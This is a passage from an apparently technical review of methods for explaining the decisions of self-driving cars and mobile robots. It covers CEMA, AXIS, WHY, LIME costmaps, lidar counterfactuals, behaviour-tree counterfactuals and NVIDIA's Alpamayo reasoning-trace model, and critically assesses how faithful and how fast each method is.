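CEMA's choice of starting point makes this less likely. For answers by purpose, CEMA rewinds only to just before the lane change, when the other car has already cut in, so traffic varies less between the futures. For answers by mechanism, it goes back further and also erases the car's previous action. Comparing only futures with similar traffic would be safer still.

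### Tests in simulation

Gyevnar and colleagues tested CEMA on four scenarios from the IGP2 paper: the lane change, the junction with the waiting car, a roundabout, and a merge into a gap that another driver leaves. Its answers agreed with the expert explanations in that paper. The experts had designed the planner, so they were well placed to judge its reasons. However, Albrecht and Gyevnar co-wrote both papers, and four scenarios is a small sample.

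A harder test added two lanes to the first scenario and raised the number of vehicles to 20. This produced 180 features, most of them irrelevant to the lane change. CEMA still identified the same main causes. This is encouraging because, with more features than simulated futures, some irrelevant behaviour could easily have matched the lane changes by chance.

Gyevnar and colleagues also repeated the analysis with between 5 and 100 futures, drawing 50 random samples of each size. The analysis identified the right causes even with small samples, and the weights became clearer as the number of futures grew.

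This could help with speed. In the original tests, IGP2 planned once per second with 30 simulations. If a counterfactual future takes as long as one of those simulations, 100 futures would take up to about three seconds. If the planner has to run a new search in each future, 100 futures could take up to 100 seconds, unless several run in parallel. Three seconds might be quick enough for a passenger, but not for a safety driver.

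In another test, the researchers gradually replaced IGP2's predictions of other vehicles' behaviour with almost uniform ones, and the weights hardly changed. Poor predictions therefore have little effect on the explanation, so the explanation reveals little about how good the predictions were. If the car changed lanes because it wrongly expected the other car to turn, the passenger might hear the same explanation as if the prediction had been correct.

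### What people thought of the answers

To compare CEMA's explanations with human ones, the researchers first showed 54 people short animations and asked them to explain the car's behaviour. From 382 usable answers, they picked 25 good ones for each of the four scenarios. In a second survey, 200 people rated a mixture of these and CEMA's explanations from 1 to 5. Half of the raters saw CEMA's explanations in bold and knew that they came from the car.

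Overall, the difference between CEMA's ratings and those of the human explanations was not significant. Gyevnar and colleagues also write that CEMA did significantly better when its explanations were not in bold. However, the coefficients in their appendix give a different picture. For people with no experience of automated driving, they imply these average ratings:

| | CEMA | Human explanations |
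|---|---|---|
| CEMA's explanations in bold | 3.31 | 3.15 |
| Nothing in bold | 3.09 | 3.10 |

CEMA's explanations did slightly better than the human ones only when people knew which were the car's, and otherwise the two were practically equal. That is still a respectable result for program-generated sentences, given that the human explanations were a selection of the best.

The effect on trust was small. Participants rated nine statements about self-driving cars, such as "I feel safe relying on a self-driving car", either before or after they saw the explanations. Those who answered afterwards rated them 0.11 points higher on average, on a five-point scale. "The decisions of self-driving cars are predictable" averaged 3.33 in this group and 3.10 in the group that answered before, while confidence in self-driving cars averaged 2.70 and 2.65. The analysis treats one person's nine answers as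 independent, which probably makes the difference look more certain than it is. Everyone also saw human explanations alongside CEMA's, so the gain can't be credited to CEMA alone.

People who rated CEMA's explanations more highly also trusted self-driving cars more. Gyevnar and colleagues suggest that CEMA may therefore be better at building trust than explanations by non-experts. But half the participants had answered the trust questions before they saw any explanation, so people who already trusted the cars may have liked the explanations more. Several participants also said they would prefer the car to drive more cautiously, and an accurate explanation may not reassure someone who objects to the manoeuvre itself.

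The researchers published an extended set of 1,308 human explanations of 14 scenarios as the HEADD dataset (Human Explanations for Autonomous Driving Decisions). *People attribute purpose to autonomous vehicles when explaining their behavior* (2025) used these scenarios to study which explanations people prefer. Participants judged explanations by purpose significantly better than counterfactual ones, and the degree to which an explanation seemed to express a purpose best predicted how good and trustworthy they found it. It made no difference whether a person or a computer was driving. This preference supports CEMA's practice of giving the purpose first, though it is evidence that such explanations are plausible, not that they are faithful.

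### Questions, features and simulators

The researchers coded every question by hand, so the conversations in the paper look more natural than they are. If a passenger asks "Why did you do that?" after the car has slowed, signalled and changed lanes, it is unclear which action "that" refers to. CEMA needs another program to work out which one before it can start.

The designers also chose the features, so explanations can only refer to those. CEMA's driving features describe how vehicles move and manoeuvre. To explain why the car slowed beside a parked van, CEMA would need features for pedestrians and a simulation in which someone might be hidden behind the van. Its explanation could then identify the hidden pedestrian as the reason, which a heat map can't do.

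The biggest obstacle to using CEMA with an end-to-end network is the need for a simulator. CEMA reuses IGP2's existing model of how traffic may develop. A network that turns camera images into a trajectory may have no such model. Engineers could put the network into a separate simulator, but they would have to generate realistic camera images for each future and decide how the other road users behave. The explanation would then partly depend on the engineers' assumptions about traffic, which may differ from those implicit in the network's decisions.

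With a suitable simulator, however, CEMA has an advantage over the docking tree in the previous section. The actual planner makes the decision in every simulated future, so CEMA counts lane changes the planner itself chose, and only the logistic regression is an approximation.

### Letting a language model ask the questions

A language model could handle a passenger's wording more flexibly, but it may not correctly identify why the car acted. Gyevnar and colleagues described the four scenarios to an early version of ChatGPT, based on GPT-3.5. It identified the right causes in two scenarios but not in the other two, even with many hints. In the junction scenario, it kept answering that the car should have given way.

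In *Integrating Counterfactual Simulations with Language Models for Explaining Multi-Agent Behaviour*, Gyevnár, Lucas and colleagues (2025) connected a language model to a driving simulator. Their system, AXIS, gives the model a text description of the scene and the user's question. The model can then have the simulator remove a vehicle, add one, change what a vehicle does from a certain moment, or report what a vehicle was doing. The simulator returns the new movements and rewards as text, and the model revises its explanation. This repeats for up to ten rounds, although most models stopped earlier.

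These requests provide the kind of test that CEMA's correlations lack. In the lane-change scenario, the model DeepSeek-R1 cited two experiments, one in which the other car did not cut in and one in which that car was removed. The self-driving car stayed in its lane in both.

The researchers tested AXIS on 22 questions about ten scenarios, including two with irrational drivers and three with hidden vehicles. Another language model, Claude 3.5, scored each explanation's correctness from 1 to 5 against an expert's account. It also used the explanation to pick the car's goal and next action from four options each. Each cell shows the result for the language model alone, then with AXIS:

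| Model | Correctness | Goal predicted | Next action predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 3.00 → 3.23 | 59% → 73% | 59% → 73% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2.64 → 3.18 | 50% → 73% | 59% → 45% |
| Llama 70B | 3.14 → 3.59 | 45% → 64% | 27% → 64% |
| o4-mini | 3.59 → 4.23 | 55% → 68% | 59% → 55% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.73 → 4.00 | 50% → 50% | 59% → 50% |

Correctness rose for all five models and goal prediction improved for four, but predictions of the next action got worse for three. With no explanation, Claude predicted 56% of the goals and 53% of the actions, so some AXIS explanations were no help or even misleading. With only 22 questions, each percentage has a standard error of about 10 points, so many of the differences could be due to chance.

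The correctness scores probably overstate how well AXIS performs. For each question, Gyevnár and colleagues used the round whose explanation scored best on correctness and user preference combined, but they did not have several rounds to choose from for the language model alone. No people rated the explanations. Claude often marked them down for leaving out exact times and distances, which a passenger might not want.

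The language model in AXIS can also misinterpret a correct simulation, a kind of error that CEMA's fixed sentences rule out. Llama, for instance, sometimes removed a vehicle it had not examined before and then based its whole explanation on that one result. Engineers can limit this risk by keeping the simulator's results next to the text. If AXIS explained that the car slowed for a pedestrian behind the van, they could check whether AXIS had ever simulated the scene without her and, if so, whether the car had still slowed.

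## Explaining a mobile robot's route and turns

People ask the same questions about indoor robots as about self-driving cars, often while standing next to the robot. Suppose a delivery robot is crossing an office with an employee walking beside it. A chair stands slightly to the right of the robot's path. A small turn would avoid the chair, but the robot turns sharply left and goes far around it, and the employee asks why.

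The possible answers depend on how the robot makes decisions:

| Method | Possible answer | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Read the votes behind the decision | "I want to get far away from obstacles" | A navigator that decides by voting |
| Remove obstacles from the robot's map and plan again | A map with the chair coloured green | A planner that can run on altered maps |
| Search for a sensor scan that changes the action | "I would have turned right if there had been a box on the left" | A controller that accepts made-up scans |
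| Trace the decision through a behaviour tree | "My safety margin was wide because I had bumped into something" | The tree, a log and a causal model |

### Votes that become sentences

A robot's decisions are easiest to explain if it already makes them for reasons that people can name. *WHY* (Korpan, Epstein and colleagues, 2017) takes its explanations from SemaFORR, a navigator that decides this way. SemaFORR starts without a map, learns about open areas and doors as it travels, and chooses one turn or forward move at a time.

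SemaFORR first applies a few fixed rules. One sends the robot towards its target if nothing is in the way, and another forbids moves that end too close to an obstacle. If these rules don't determine the action, 11 small procedures called advisors each score the remaining actions from 0 to 10. Each advisor represents one reason, and the robot takes the action with the highest total.

Suppose that only three advisors vote in the office, with these invented scores:

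| Advisor | Slight left | Sharp left | Slight right | Sharp right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Get close to the target | 9 | 1 | 9 | 1 |
| Get far away from obstacles | 3 | 10 | 1 | 2 |
| Turn away from nearby obstacles | 7 | 10 | 1 | 10 |
| Total | 19 | 21 | 11 | 13 |

The robot turns sharply left. To decide which reasons to mention, the WHY program calculates how much each advisor prefers this action to the others:

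t = (score for the action − advisor's average score) / standard deviation of the advisor's scores

An advisor that gave every action a 10 would have no preference among them. Here, t is 1.47 for getting far away from obstacles, 0.71 for turning away from them and −0.87 for getting close to the target. WHY translates values between 0.75 and 1.5 as "want", higher values as "really want", and values between −1.5 and −0.75 as "don't want". It leaves out advisors whose t is between −0.75 and 0.75. The answer is therefore roughly "Although I don't want to get further from our target, I decided to turn left a lot because I want to get far away from obstacles".

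This explanation is true of the controller because the votes determined the turn, but it can leave out a decisive vote. Here it doesn't mention the third advisor, without which slight left would have won by 12 to 11. Korpan and colleagues omit such advisors because they contribute relatively little. However, t compares the chosen action with the average of all the actions, while the outcome may depend on the chosen action's lead over the runner-up.

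The employee might also ask how sure the robot is. WHY combines two measures:

G = 2p(1 − p)

T = (total for the action − average total) / standard deviation of the totals

where p is the action's total as a share of the maximum possible. The confidence level is (0.5 − G) × T. For the sharp left turn, p is 21/30, G is 0.42 and T is 1.05, so the confidence is about 0.08. By WHY's thresholds, the robot is "only somewhat" sure.

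Korpan and colleagues use G to measure agreement, and WHY expresses values above 0.45 as "My reasons conflict". But G depends only on the total points the advisors give an action. If each of the three advisors gave an action 5 points, they would agree perfectly, yet G would be 0.5 and the robot would report a conflict.

If the employee asks why the robot didn't turn slightly left, WHY compares each advisor's t for the two actions and mentions the advisors whose t values differ by more than 1. The robot would reply that it had considered a slight turn because that would get them closer to the target, but felt "slightly more strongly" about a sharp turn because it would take them far from obstacles.

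The calculations are simple enough to run while the robot moves. Korpan and colleagues simulated trips to 230 destinations on an office floor of 60 by 90 metres. Over almost 108,000 decisions, an explanation took 2.5 milliseconds on average. The robot's explanations used the phrase "not sure" for 55% of the decisions made by vote and "really sure" for only 2.4%. These percentages depend on thresholds that the researchers chose after looking at thousands of decisions. The researchers had not yet tested the wording with people.

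They also suggest that other robots could run SemaFORR alongside their own controllers and use WHY to explain what those controllers do. That would give up the method's main advantage, because the explanations would sound just as convincing but their reasons would come from advisors that had not chosen the turn.

### Removing the chair from the map

Many robots use two planners. A global planner finds a route to the destination, and a local planner adjusts the next stretch several times a second to avoid obstacles. The local planner works from a costmap, a small overhead map of the robot's surroundings. Halilović and Krivić (2024), in *Towards Fast Visual Explanations of Local Path Planning with LIME and GAN*, apply LIME to a widely used local planner called TEB.

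For a photograph, LIME greys out patches of the image. For a costmap, it removes obstacles:

1. Divide the map into obstacles or parts of obstacles.
2. Replace a random selection of them with free space, and run the planner on the altered map.
3. Measure how far the new path deviates from the global route by adding up the distance from each point to the nearest point on the route.
4. After many repetitions, fit a weighted sum that predicts the deviation from which obstacles are present.

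Suppose that there is also a wall to the robot's left and that the planner produces these deviations:

| Obstacles on the map | Deviation |
|---|---|
| Chair and wall | 12 |
| Chair only | 16 |
| Wall only | 1 |
| Neither | 1 |

If all four maps count equally, the chair's weight is the average of 12 − 1 and 16 − 1, which is 13. The wall's weight is −2. Halilović and Krivić colour obstacles green if they increase the deviation and red if they reduce it, with stronger colours for larger weights. The employee would see a bright green chair and a faintly red wall. The wall is red because it stops the robot from swinging even wider.

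A map without the chair is something the planner could really encounter, unlike a photograph with grey patches. But some edited maps are still artificial. The program may cut the chair in two and remove only half. And if the robot can't see behind the chair, replacing it with free space assumes that nothing is there.

The researchers tested the method on a TIAGo robot in their lab. In one test, a chair blocked a doorway, and the robot stopped and rotated to look for a way past. LIME coloured the chair green because the robot would have followed its route if the chair had not been there. In another test, a bin blocked one of two gaps, and LIME gave the bin more weight than the box beside it.

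The explanation comes from how the actual planner behaves on altered maps, so only the weighted sum is an approximation. But the deviation is a single number, so the colours can't show why the robot went left instead of right. If the global route already passes well clear of the chair, there is no deviation to explain. The planner must also be deterministic, because otherwise a random change in the path could look like the effect of an obstacle. This rules out planners that try random paths.

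LIME is too slow to keep up with the robot, because it has to rerun the TEB planner for each altered map, and TEB makes a new plan every 200 milliseconds. Halilović and Krivić therefore use LIME in advance to produce examples, and train a generative adversarial network (GAN) on 240 of them. A GAN consists of one network that produces images and another that tries to tell them from real ones. Their GAN turns a costmap with the two paths drawn on it into a coloured explanation in 0.25 seconds.

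This is nearly fast enough, but the GAN generates its explanations without querying the planner. LIME approximates the planner and the GAN approximates LIME, so either approximation can introduce errors. The researchers judged the GAN's images by eye and found blurred colours and some differences on less important stretches of wall, though the main obstacles remained clear. They had not systematically tested the GAN in very complex surroundings.

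### Searching for a scan that changes the turn

A learned controller may not have votes to read or a separate map to edit. In *Realistic Counterfactual Explanations for Machine Learning-Controlled Mobile Robots using 2D LiDAR*, Remman and Lekkas (2025) explain the decisions of a neural network that drives a TurtleBot3, a small research robot. The robot's lidar uses a laser to measure the distance to the nearest object in 180 directions, two degrees apart. The network receives these distances and the goal's position, and outputs a forward speed and a turning speed.

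A counterfactual for this network is a scan that would have made it act differently. An existing method called DiCE can search for one by changing the readings directly, but in the researchers' test the result looked like noise. Neighbouring readings usually come from the same object, so a realistic scan can't change them independently. Remman and Lekkas therefore search for objects to place around the robot, using a genetic algorithm, which imitates natural selection:

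1. Describe each virtual obstacle with six numbers for its shape (circle or rectangle), position, orientation and size.
2. Create 100 random arrangements of obstacles.
3. For each arrangement, calculate what the lidar would measure, combine this with the real scan and give the result to the network.
4. Score the arrangements. Keep the ten best, mix their numbers to create new arrangements, and change some numbers at random.
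5. Repeat for up to 100 generations.

The score is

−λ₁ × (distance of the action from the requested range) − λ₂ × (average change in the readings)

where the two λs set how much each part matters. A perfect score is zero, and any arrangement with an obstacle too close to the robot is ruled out.

In the first real-world test, the floor was clear and the researchers asked what would make the robot reverse. The counterfactuals they show all have an obstacle directly in front of the robot. When they placed a cardboard box there, the robot did start by reversing.

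Remman and Lekkas then tried to use the method to make the robot crash. With a large box in front of it, the robot reversed to the left. They searched for a scan that would make it drive forwards, and found that adding more obstacles in front should do so. When they put a small box next to the large one, the robot did move forwards at first, but it then manoeuvred back and forth and drove around both boxes. The counterfactual correctly predicted the robot's next action but didn't help predict what it would do over the next few seconds. They recognise this as a limitation of the method for chains of decisions.

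A third test most resembles the chair example. Given a simulated scan with a box 2.5 metres ahead, the network turned left. The researchers then looked for changes to the scan that would make it turn right. All 100 of the resulting counterfactuals had obstacles only on the left.

The employee asked about a chair and might be puzzled by an answer about an imaginary box. In all three tests, the method combined the real and virtual scans by taking the smaller distance in each direction. It could therefore add obstacles but never remove one, so it could not have found the answer "if the chair hadn't been there". An alternative setting lets a virtual obstacle replace a real reading even when the virtual obstacle is further away, which could hide the chair.

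This network also turns left when nothing is in its way. With a wall on each side and the goal straight ahead, it commanded a left turn at 42% of its maximum turning speed, which Remman and Lekkas attribute to a preference for approaching the goal from the left. Someone who saw the robot turn left around a chair could easily assume the chair caused the whole turn, so it would be worth checking what the robot does without the chair.

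The method only needs to supply scans and read the resulting commands, so it could also explain conventional controllers. As with the docking ship, each counterfactual's action comes from the controller itself, so it correctly describes what the controller would do with that scan. But the calculation took 206 seconds in the first real-world test and 40 seconds in the second. By then, the robot would be long past the chair. The docking ship's search took a fraction of a second, but it had far fewer inputs to change.

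### Tracing a turn back to an earlier bump

The robot might also swing wide because of something that happened a minute earlier. *Temporal Counterfactual Explanations of Behaviour Tree Decisions* (Love, Andriella and Alenyà, 2025) presents a method for finding such causes in robots that run on behaviour trees.

A behaviour tree organises a robot's small tasks. The robot works through the tree from the top at regular intervals, and each pass is called a tick. The ends of the branches are conditions, which check something, and actions, which do something. Each reports success or failure, and an action can also report that it is still running. Two kinds of node control the order:

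- A **sequence** runs its branches from left to right and stops as soon as one does not succeed.
- A **fallback** also runs them from left to right, but stops as soon as one does not fail.

Suppose the office robot's tree is a sequence with three branches. The first, "Set margin", sets the safety margin to wide if the robot has just bumped into something and otherwise leaves it unchanged. The second is a fallback with the condition "Path clear?" and the action "Plan detour", which chooses a narrow or wide detour depending on the margin. The third is "Drive". At tick 1 the robot brushes against a table, so the margin becomes wide. At tick 40 the chair blocks its path, and the robot plans a wide detour.

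While the robot runs, Love and colleagues log every change in its variables and the result of every node. They also build a causal model, a graph with arrows from causes to effects. They can derive part of this graph automatically from the tree, since "Plan detour" can run only if "Path clear?" fails. Engineers have to supply the rest, including which variables each node reads and changes and how the surroundings behave.

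If the employee asks why the detour was wide and not narrow, the program does the following:

1. Restore the situation at tick 40 from the log.
2. Use the graph to find everything that could have influenced the choice of detour.
3. Change one of these things at a time, recalculate its effects, and keep the changes that lead to a narrow detour.
4. If no single change works, try two at once, and so on up to a limit.

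If the chair were removed, "Path clear?" would succeed and "Plan detour" would not run, so the robot would make no detour at all, rather than a narrow one. With a normal margin, the detour would have been narrow, so it was wide because the margin was wide. The chair explains why the robot made a detour, but not why the detour was wide. LIME's green highlighting of the chair does not show this difference.

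The employee can then ask why the margin was wide. The margin at the start of tick 40 is the same as at the end of tick 39, so the program can repeat the search in tick 39. Each such question goes back only one tick, so a practical system would have to skip the ticks in which the margin didn't change. The search finds the bump when it reaches tick 1.

To test the method, Love and colleagues changed one starting variable, ran the tree again and looked for the first difference in behaviour. They then asked why it occurred and checked whether the answers included the changed variable. The answers included it in all 687 cases where behaviour differed on randomly generated trees, and none took longer than 0.4 seconds. They also included it in all 196 such cases on a larger simulated tree with 33 nodes, for a robot that runs memory exercises, taking 0.5 seconds on average and 1.3 seconds at most.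 This is quick enough for a conversation with a moving robot, but not for every control cycle.

The perfect result is less impressive than it sounds, because the causal model used the tree's own functions and the rules of the simulation. On a real robot, engineers would have to write some of those rules. If they forgot to record that "Set margin" changes the margin, the search could never reach the bump. The method also assumes that the same situation always has the same outcome, which is not true of slipping wheels or noisy sensors. And it can find too many causes. In the memory exercise, each question had ten valid explanations on average, and some had as many as 37.

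The researchers gave the same information to two language models, which named the changed variable in between 6% and 53% of cases, depending on the model and the instructions. The models took between 2 and 24 seconds on average to answer, and sometimes cited variables that did not exist. They had only 14 and 32 billion parameters, so larger models might do better, but their answers would still not be guaranteed to match the tree.

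### Why not through the corridor?

If the employee asks why the robot came through the office instead of the corridor, the reason probably lies in a route that it planned before setting off. Korpan and Epstein (2018), in *Toward Natural Explanations for a Robot's Navigation Plans*, answer by comparing the robot's route with the one the person probably has in mind. Their program, Why-Plan, assumes that people want the shortest route, while the robot's planner also tries to avoid crowds. It plans both routes and compares them by both standards:

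D_H = length of the robot's route − length of the person's route

D_R = crowding cost of the robot's route − crowding cost of the person's route

In one simulated example, D_H was 9.6 and D_R was −6,729. The robot said that there might be a somewhat shorter way, but "I think mine is a lot less crowded". The program took 4.9 milliseconds on average, so the robot could prepare an explanation at every step and give it only when asked.

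The robot's explanation about crowding accurately reflects how it chose its route, because the planner used those crowding costs. But the robot is guessing at the person's route. If the employee prefers the corridor because it is quieter or has fewer doors, the answer doesn't address that reason. Korpan and Epstein also acknowledge that the robot and the employee may know different things. For example, the employee may have just seen that the corridor is empty.

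In *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems*, Sarwar (2025) avoids guessing by adding the person's suggestion to the planning problem as a requirement. The program then plans again and compares the two plans. In the corridor example, it would require a route through the corridor and might report that the trip takes 40 seconds longer. This method needs access to the planner and its model of the world, and the quality of the answer depends on the new plan. If the planner finds no route, one may still exist, because no method can settle every planning problem for systems that combine discrete decisions with continuous motion. Sarwar therefore also uses bounded reachability analysis, which examines what the system can reach within a set limit, to try to prove that no plan exists.

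Another option is to work backwards from the route the person suggested. *Why Did My Robot Choose This Path?* combines shortest-path search with inverse optimisation to explain the routes of off-road robots. Inverse optimisation looks for the weights that would make a given route the best one. In the office, the explanation might be that the robot would use the corridor if it were half as crowded. If a chair is blocking the corridor, the employee may be able to move it. *Framework for the Planning of Affordance-Based Explanations in Robot Path Planning* describes robots with information about what people can do with objects, so an explanation can mention that the chair is movable.

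On a long route, it would be tedious to explain every turn. Chen, Boggess and Feng (2020), in *Towards Transparent Robotic Planning via Contrastive Explanations*, explain only the places where the choice of action matters. In their example, a robot moves across a grid, and each move has a one-in-ten chance of leaving it where it is. At one square, it can go east or south. The expected remaining distance is

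East: 0.9 × 5.555 + 0.1 × 6.666 ≈ 5.67

South: 0.9 × 9.999 + 0.1 × 6.666 ≈ 9.67

The gap of 4 exceeds the chosen threshold, so the square is critical and gets an explanation. HIGHLIGHTS selects clips to show people in much the same way.

Chen and colleagues give two reasons for going east. It leads to the shortest route, and it leaves the robot four choices later on instead of two. But if the planner minimised only distance, the robot would have gone east even with fewer choices later, so "because it leads to the most flexible future route" would be a false explanation.

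In a survey of 100 people, the shortest-route reason and the flexibility reason both made the robot's moves easier to understand than a bare description did. The shortest-route reason also raised trust significantly, while the flexibility reason hardly raised it. Explaining only the critical squares saved time but reduced understanding and trust, even though the other squares did not affect the route's length.

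## Driving models that write their reasons before acting

The office robot's sentences come from a program that fills in fixed phrases, but researchers have also trained driving networks to write their own. Kim, Rohrbach and colleagues did this in 2018 with BDD-X, a set of driving videos for which people had described what the driver did and why. Their system wrote a sentence for each manoeuvre, which did not affect the driving. It based the sentence on the controller's attention weights, which resemble those in Kim and Canny's steering network.

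In newer models, the text comes before the action. *Alpamayo-R1* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2025) presents a vision-language-action model (VLA) from NVIDIA that writes a short reasoning trace, such as "nudging to the right to avoid construction barriers", and then plans a path that can depend on it. The text can therefore be one of the causes of the action, unlike a caption written afterwards, although this order doesn't guarantee that the text has any effect.

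### From camera images to a path

NVIDIA released the model in December 2025 and later renamed it Alpamayo 1. It plans in four steps:

1. **Take in the scene.** The model receives four recent images from each of four cameras, the car's recent motion and a text prompt. It converts them into tokens, the small units that language models process.
2. **Write the reasons.** A vision-language model called Cosmos-Reason, the backbone of the system, writes the trace one token at a time. Each token depends on the scene and on the text so far.
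3. **Plan the controls.** A smaller network, the action expert, produces 64 pairs of numbers, one for each tenth of a second. Each pair consists of an acceleration and a curvature, the same 1/r that PilotNet outputs.
4. **Calculate the path.** A simple model of a moving vehicle turns the controls into positions and headings for the next 6.4 seconds.

NVIDIA's model card, *Alpamayo 1* (2025), lists 8.2 billion parameters for the backbone and 2.3 billion for the action expert. Before training the backbone to drive, NVIDIA trained it on 3.7 million questions and answers about images and video to develop physical common sense.

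The action expert uses flow matching, a relative of the diffusion methods that generate images. During training, Wang and colleagues mix the correct controls c with random noise ε:

a(t) = t c + (1 − t) ε

At t = 0 this is pure noise, and at t = 1 it is the correct controls. The network learns to predict the direction from one to the other, c − ε. On the road, it starts from noise and moves in small steps:

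a(t + δ) = a(t) + δ × v(a(t), scene, text)

where v is the predicted direction and δ is the step size. Suppose that the correct acceleration at some moment is −2 m/s² and the random starting value is +1. The direction is −3, so ten steps of 0.1 each lower the value by 0.3 and end at −2. A different random start can lead to a different path, perhaps to the left of an obstacle instead of the right.

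The formula for v includes both the scene and the text, so the action expert could plan a good path from the images and ignore the text. The expert receives the backbone's internal record of all the images, motion and words the backbone has processed. *Latency Analysis and Optimization of Alpamayo 1 via Efficient Trajectory Generation* (Jeon, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports that this record takes up about 454 MB for a trace of 20 tokens. The 64 planned steps add 9.44 MB. If every token takes up the same space, the record holds about 3,080 tokens, and the trace makes up less than 1% of them.

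A small share of the record can still have a large influence, since one word such as "stop" may matter more than hundreds of tokens representing sky. But the record of a word can contain information about the scene that the word does not express. In the van example, the trace could mention only the zebra crossing even though the braking depended on the pedestrian.

### Who writes the reasons

The model learned to write traces by imitating examples for 700,000 segments of recorded driving. Wang and colleagues found that some explanations in earlier collections of this kind were vague, such as advice to be cautious, while others listed irrelevant conditions, such as sunny weather. Some also referred to events after the decision, because the annotators had watched the whole video.

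They call their own labels chains of causation. A human annotator writes one like this:

1. Start from the moment of decision, which for most reactions is half a second before the car changes its behaviour.
2. Watch only the two seconds before that moment, and list anything that could have influenced the decision, such as a traffic light or a pedestrian.
3. Watch the next six seconds and choose what the driver did from a fixed list. It has seven options for speed, such as yielding, and eight for sideways movement, such as changing lanes.
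4. Write a short text that links the decision to the causes already listed, along with the route or traffic rules where they matter.

A second annotator checks every label, and experienced auditors check 10% to 20% of them again. Annotators should prefer the most immediate cause. For example, if the car is second in the queue at a red light, the label should mention the stopped car in front, not the light. If nothing in the first two seconds explains the decision, the annotator marks the cause as unobserved.

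People write or verify about a tenth of the labels, and large vision-language models such as GPT-5 write the rest by a similar procedure. To check the results, Wang and colleagues had GPT-5 answer true-or-false questions about 2,000 samples, and its answers agreed with human evaluation 92% of the time. The structured labels scored 132.8% higher on cause and effect than free-form explanations. GPT-5 may overlook mistakes that similar models make when they write the labels, so its agreement with people is more reassuring than the higher score.

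The two-second window is long enough to include the pedestrian in the van example. She disappears half a second before the car slows, so an annotator would have seen her and could name her as the cause. The released model's images cover only 0.4 seconds, so none of them shows her by the time the car begins to slow. A trace written at that moment could include her only as a guess.

The labels also explain a recorded person's driving rather than the network's own. They give an observer's account of why the person braked or turned, and the network learns to write similar accounts while it plans its own path. This trains it to produce explanations that are plausible in Jacovi and Goldberg's sense. Whether they are also faithful depends on how the text and the path are connected inside the network.

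### Rewarding text that matches the path

Imitation alone left text and path loosely connected. In one scene, the trace had the car stopping at a stop sign and then accelerating, but the planned path stopped halfway and never continued. Wang and colleagues therefore added a stage of reinforcement learning. The model produces several combinations of text and path for the same scene, and training makes those with above-average rewards more likely. The reward has three parts:

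- **Text quality.** A large reasoning model compares the trace with the label and grades it from 0 to 5.
- **Agreement.** A program converts the planned path into simple actions, such as "gentle decelerate" or "steer left". It then looks for the intended manoeuvre in the text. The reward is 1 if the two match in both speed and steering, and 0 if they don't or if the program cannot interpret the text.
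- **Path quality.** The model loses points for collisions, jerky motion and distance from the human driver's path.

The first version of the paper gives these results for a model with 0.5 billion parameters. Path error is the average distance from the path that the human driver took:

| Training | Path error | Text grade | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 2.12 m | 3.1 | 0.62 |
| Plus reward for text quality | 2.19 m | 4.5 | 0.53 |
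| Plus rewards for text quality and agreement | 1.92 m | 4.5 | 0.85 |
| Plus all three rewards | 1.94 m | 4.4 | 0.83 |

The second row shows that judging a driving model by its explanations can be misleading. The explanations improved by 45%, but they matched the planned path less often than before, and the path itself got slightly worse.

With the agreement reward, the score rose by 37%, from 0.62 to 0.85. That is a large gain, but the model had trained on the same measure that produced the score. About one trace in seven still failed the check.

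The check also covers only what the car does. "Slowing for the pedestrian" and "slowing for the parked van" would both match a path on which the car slows, so both would get an agreement reward of 1. The text grade does cover causes, but it compares them with the label, which is about the human driver. None of the rewards depends on whether the cause in the text is what made the network brake.

### Planning and driving results

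To find out whether writing reasons improves planning, Wang and colleagues fine-tuned the same 0.5-billion-parameter model in three ways. They had each version produce six possible paths per scene and measured how far the best one was from the human driver's path over six seconds:

| Output | Ordinary scenes | Difficult scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Path only | 0.834 m | 0.994 m |
| Simple actions, then path | 0.821 m | 0.928 m |
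| Reasons, then path | 0.794 m | 0.868 m |

In difficult scenes, the model's error was about 12% lower when it wrote reasons than when it gave only a path. Roughly half of that gain also appeared when the model listed simple actions without reasons, so naming the manoeuvre may account for much of the benefit. Training on the labels could also have improved the network's general understanding of traffic, in which case the text might contribute little once the car is driving. To separate these possibilities, researchers have to change the text or the image and see whether the path changes.

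The results are also positive when the model controls a simulated car. The current version of the paper, from January 2026, reports 35% fewer close encounters with other road users than for the path-only model. According to the article *Training Cars to Reason*, the rates were 17% without reasoning and 11% with it, in 75 simulated scenarios. That is a difference of only four or five scenarios. (The paper's first version gave 17% and 11% as the rates of leaving the road, and 4% and 3% as the rates of close encounters.)

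In these simulations, other vehicles and pedestrians repeat their recorded movements whatever the car does, so a pedestrian could not, for example, respond to the car's slowing by crossing. Wang and colleagues also tested the model in a real car, which drove through city traffic without human intervention, but the only example they show is an intersection with a traffic light.

The released model drove an average of 0.73 km between incidents in a larger test of 910 simulated scenarios. By August 2026, NVIDIA's *LLM Info* (2026) listed 1.37 km for its successor, Alpamayo 1.5, and 1.50 km for Alpamayo 2 Super, which has 34 billion parameters. NVIDIA ran all these tests itself.

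### A tenth of a second or four seconds

Wang and colleagues give 100 milliseconds as a typical limit for real-time driving, and they report that Alpamayo-R1 needs 99. It spends about 20 milliseconds processing the images and other inputs, 70 writing a trace of 40 tokens and 9 generating the path. Without the trace, it would need 29 milliseconds.

Jeon and colleagues measured much longer times for the released model:

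| Version | Hardware | Text | Paths | Time | Distance at 50 km/h |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpamayo-R1, path only | RTX 6000 Pro Blackwell | none | not stated | 0.029 s | 0.4 m |
| Alpamayo-R1 | RTX 6000 Pro Blackwell | 40 tokens | not stated | 0.099 s | 1.4 m |
| Released model | DGX Spark | 11–20 tokens | 1 | about 4 s | 56 m |
| Released model | DGX Spark | 11–20 tokens for each path | 6 | 13.33 s | 185 m |
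| Released model, optimised | DGX Spark | 11–20 tokens, shared | 6 | 4.10 s | 57 m |

On the DGX Spark, a desktop machine, the model wrote about ten tokens per second, so a single token took about as long as the entire process in the NVIDIA paper, which took 99 milliseconds. Part of the difference comes from the hardware, but model size probably matters too. Wang and colleagues do not state which size they timed, and many of their experiments used a model with 0.5 billion parameters, about a twentieth of the released model's total. The 99-millisecond figure may therefore not apply to the released model.

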